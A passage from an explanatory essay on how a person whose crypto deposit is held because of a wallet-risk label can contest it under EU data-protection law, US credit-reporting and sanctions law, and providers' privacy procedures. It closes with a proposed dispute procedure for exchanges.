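A provider could also argue that SCHUFA's score predicted whether a person would repay a debt, while a wallet score describes an address's past. A court would have to extend the ruling to cover wallet scores. The strongest reason to do so is that a customer whose deposit is refused is just as unable to get an explanation as one who is refused a loan.

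Extending it could severely affect providers. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a provider whose score counted as the decision would need one of the exceptions. Ana has no contract with the provider and never gave it her consent, so the exceptions for contract and consent wouldn't apply. Article 76 authorises automated decisions by firms with anti-money-laundering duties, which generally don't include companies that only sell labels. Unless a national law authorised the score, the provider might have no lawful basis for it. A court that wanted to avoid that result could find that the exchange's staff had made the decision, and Ana would then need the exchange to explain a label that it doesn't understand.

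Regulators enforce these rules. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated refusals of credit-card applications. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) discusses the fine in light of Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

The law may change. The European Commission has proposed no longer framing Article 22 as a right not to face automated decisions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The digital-rights group EDRi welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according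 to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition could have helped a provider argue that the law doesn't cover an address it can't connect to a name. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Explaining a label without revealing the method

A provider that has to explain its score may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed that defence. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that showed very good credit standing, and explained its method only by saying that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

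The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. The CJEU suggested that a court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

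For Ana, an adequate explanation might read: "On 3 March 2026 your address supplied an input to the same transaction as an address belonging to the market. Without that link, your score would have been 12 instead of 88." The details are invented, but they show that a useful explanation needs to reveal little, since the transaction and the co-spend heuristic are already public. Ana could reply that the transaction was a CoinJoin, and an analyst could check this.

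Behavioural clustering is harder to explain, because the useful part of the explanation may be the pattern that the provider wants to hide. In such cases, the CJEU requires the company to give the allegedly secret material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would expose someone else's personal data, such as the name of a victim who reported an address. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, because the regulator or court has to weigh each case.

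That procedure resembles the sealed disclosure in the *Sterlingov* case, except that Ana can use it without being on trial. But if the regulator withholds the pattern, she has to rely on its staff to notice any mistake, and they may know less about blockchains than the provider does.

The GDPR's right to an explanation also applies only to automated decisions. If an analyst genuinely reviews the deposit and decides to hold it, Ana gets the human judgement she wanted but may lose the right to have the score explained. Article 76 should partly fix this for exchange customers, because it covers decisions "resulting from" automated processes, including those in which a person takes part.

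### Writing to the provider

Ana can also contact the provider directly. Chainalysis' *Privacy Disclosures for the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom* (2022) lists rights of access, correction, deletion and objection, and a right to restrict the use of data whose accuracy someone contests. To use these rights, she would fill in a form or write to the company's privacy department in New York. Chainalysis promises to reply within 30 days where the law requires it, though the reply may be a request for more time. If she disagrees with the answer, she can complain to the Portuguese regulator, although Chainalysis names the Danish one as its lead supervisor.

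This is a general privacy procedure, and the disclosures don't set out a separate one for disputing an address label. They mostly describe data about Chainalysis's own customers and website visitors, and they state that the rights "do not apply to non-UK and non-EEA citizens". The GDPR protects people in the EU regardless of nationality, so that sentence should not deter a Brazilian living in Lisbon.

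TRM Labs' policy, updated in October 2026, is clearer about people in Ana's position. An earlier version applied to people when they interacted with the company, while the new one also covers people whose information it processes, including anyone identified in connection with an address that its analytics link to crime "on reasonable grounds". TRM Labs says that being in its system doesn't mean a person is suspected of wrongdoing. It acknowledges that public information can be wrong or out of date, and says it confirms significant details with further evidence where reasonably feasible. Its sources can include people-search companies and social-media intelligence platforms, so it may well know Ana's name.

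Some smaller providers also tell people where to send such requests. Crystal Intelligence has a privacy statement covering its blockchain checks and the rights of the people it holds data on. CUBE AI has one company in California and another in Lithuania. It names both as jointly responsible for its main intelligence dataset and lets people exercise their rights against either, so a European doesn't first have to work out which one controls the data. Elliptic is based in London, so UK data-protection law gives people similar rights against it.

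When Ana writes to a provider, she has to show that the address is hers, so a provider that knew only the address learns her name. Chainalysis says it will use information sent with a privacy request only to verify the person's identity. Ana has to trust that promise, and a wrongly labelled person has particular reason to be nervous about doing so.

A request for correction is most likely to succeed against a false statement of fact, such as "This address belongs to a drug market." A score of 88 is an estimate, which the provider can defend as reasonable even if Ana is innocent, so she has a better chance if she disputes the attribution behind the score. If the provider corrects the attribution, the GDPR generally requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Without that notice, another exchange could hold Ana's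 next deposit even after she had cleared her name with the first.

Freezes by stablecoin issuers are harder to contest. Circle's long-standing policy is to block an address only to protect its network's security or to comply with a law or legal order. If Circle froze Ana's address because of an order, it can't lift the freeze just because it agrees with her, so she has to go to whoever issued the order. Tether's alleged refusal to explain a freeze is part of the dispute in Conduit's lawsuit.

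### The same hold in the United States

If Ana lived in the United States, she would have no general federal right to see what the exchange or the provider holds on her. California and some other states have privacy laws that let people see and correct their data, but these laws exempt much financial and publicly available data.

The Bank Secrecy Act bars the exchange from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report about it. The secrecy covers the report and any information that would reveal whether one exists, but not the underlying facts, such as the deposit or the provider's label. So the exchange could lawfully tell Ana that a provider had linked her address to a drug market. A cautious compliance officer may still say nothing to avoid the risk of disclosing a report, which is a crime, since refusing to explain a hold usually isn't one.

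The Act also protects the exchange from being sued for filing a report on Ana or for failing to tell her about it. This protection exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop firms from reporting real crimes. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a firm must have acted in good faith to receive it. As worded, the protection covers the report but not the hold on her funds. Ana probably can't win damages for being wrongly reported, but she can sue to get her 6,000 USDC back.

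Where she should take her complaint depends on who blocked the money and why.

| Why Ana can't use her money | What she can file | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange chose to hold it | A complaint, then a contract claim | The exchange, then an arbitrator or a court |
| An issuer froze her tokens | A request, then a lawsuit | The issuer, then a court |
| A firm mistook her for someone on the sanctions list | A request to unblock the money | OFAC |
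| She or her address is on the sanctions list | A petition for removal, then a lawsuit | OFAC, then a federal judge |
| The government seized the money | A claim in the forfeiture case | A federal judge |

A contract claim against an exchange is often difficult because the terms may let the exchange suspend accounts at its discretion and may require private arbitration. An arbitrator can order the exchange to return the money, but the decision usually stays private and doesn't help the next customer with the same label. A person who bought tokens from another holder may have no contract with the issuer, but can try a claim for conversion, which means wrongfully keeping someone else's property.

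A petition to leave the sanctions list can argue that OFAC had too little basis for the listing or that circumstances have changed. The petitioner can ask for a meeting and receives a written decision, but OFAC has no fixed deadline, and judges who review its decisions usually defer to it. Most illicit labels are a provider's own conclusions and aren't based on the sanctions list, so a petition to OFAC can't remove them.

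The rules protect users much better when the government seizes money and wants to keep it than when an exchange holds a deposit on its own initiative. In a civil forfeiture case, prosecutors have to prove that the property is connected to a crime. Even then, a person who acquired it later can keep it by proving that they paid fair value and neither knew nor had reason to suspect that it was subject to forfeiture. Ana handed over a car and has a sale contract, so this defence fits her case well. Her exchange can hold her deposit without going to court or proving anything.

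### Credit-reporting law

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act could in principle give Ana much of what the GDPR gives Europeans. It requires consumer reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. They must show people their files, investigate disputes (usually within 30 days) and delete whatever they can't verify. A company that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and name the agency.

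The Act has already helped someone whom a screening tool wrongly connected to crime. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a car dealer received a credit report that flagged a woman trying to buy a car as a possible match for a drug trafficker on the sanctions list. The two women had similar names but different birth dates. Trans Union argued that the alert was not part of her credit file, partly because another company maintained the sanctions data, but a federal appeals court applied the Act to the alert.

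The Act covers a wallet score only if the score is a report about a consumer that companies use, or expect to use, to decide on eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes, including some transactions that the consumer initiates. A provider could argue that its report describes an address and that it sells the report for crime prevention. This argument is strongest when the provider doesn't know who owns the address, and weaker if the provider has linked the address to Ana's name or the exchange uses the score to decide whether she may keep an account. The report doesn't have to concern a loan, since the Act already applies to ChexSystems, which tells American banks about customers' past account problems.

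The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* shows another limit. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had misleading sanctions alerts in the files of 8,185 class members, but it had sent the alerts to businesses for only 1,853 of them during the period at issue. The Court allowed only those 1,853 to seek damages for the inaccurate alerts. By the same reasoning, a person could not sue in federal court over a false label in a provider's database unless someone else had received the label.

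### Would an explanation tip off criminals?

The case for secrecy is that a launderer who learns of an investigation can move other money, destroy records and warn accomplices. A launderer who learns which label stopped a deposit also learns which addresses the provider has identified, and could send small test deposits from fifty addresses to find the ones that still work. These risks are serious, particularly in the first hours after a theft.

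But a customer whose deposit is held already knows that something is wrong. Naming the deposit and the general reason for the hold would reveal fairly little more, whereas disclosing a police investigation or the exact clustering pattern could reveal a great deal. The exchange could therefore tell Ana enough to answer the accusation and withhold the rest. A launderer can test fifty addresses, see which deposits go through, and so learn most of what a short explanation would reveal. Requiring proof of identity before giving more detail would also deter many criminals, though not those who use recruits with genuine papers.

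Britain already limits how long money can stay frozen on an undisclosed suspicion. A firm that suspects it is handling criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the firm must wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days. The court can exclude the customer from part of the hearing and withhold sensitive information, but the authorities still have to justify the extension to an independent judge.

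European rules on police records offer a different model. When police refuse to show someone their data, the person can ask the data-protection regulator to check it on their behalf. The regulator may report only that it has carried out the check. That is unsatisfying for the person, but it does mean that someone outside the police has examined the data.

An exchange could combine these ideas without seeing a single police file. For Ana's deposit, the procedure might be:

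1. On the first day, the exchange tells her that it is holding the 6,000 USDC and asks for evidence of where the money came from.
2. After seven days, unless an authority has asked for silence, it tells her which address caused the problem, the category of the label and the name of the provider.
3. If she disputes the label, a reviewer who works for neither company sees her documents and the provider's evidence, and gives her a short written answer.
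4. After 30 days, the exchange releases the money unless an authority or a court has ordered it to continue the hold.

The time limits are illustrative. A shorter delay would be fairer to innocent customers but riskier in a fast-moving theft. The reviewer would probably be affordable because most people won't use the procedure. The earlier example of a million wallets produced 10,890 flags. If one flagged person in twenty disputed the label and each dispute took two hours, the reviews would take about 1,090 hours, a little over half a year's work for one person.

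A deadline might also lead an exchange to return a suspicious deposit and close the account on the same day instead of investigating. Ana would get her money back but keep the label, and a real launderer would get the money back too. To prevent this, the right to dispute a label would have to continue after the exchange closes the account.
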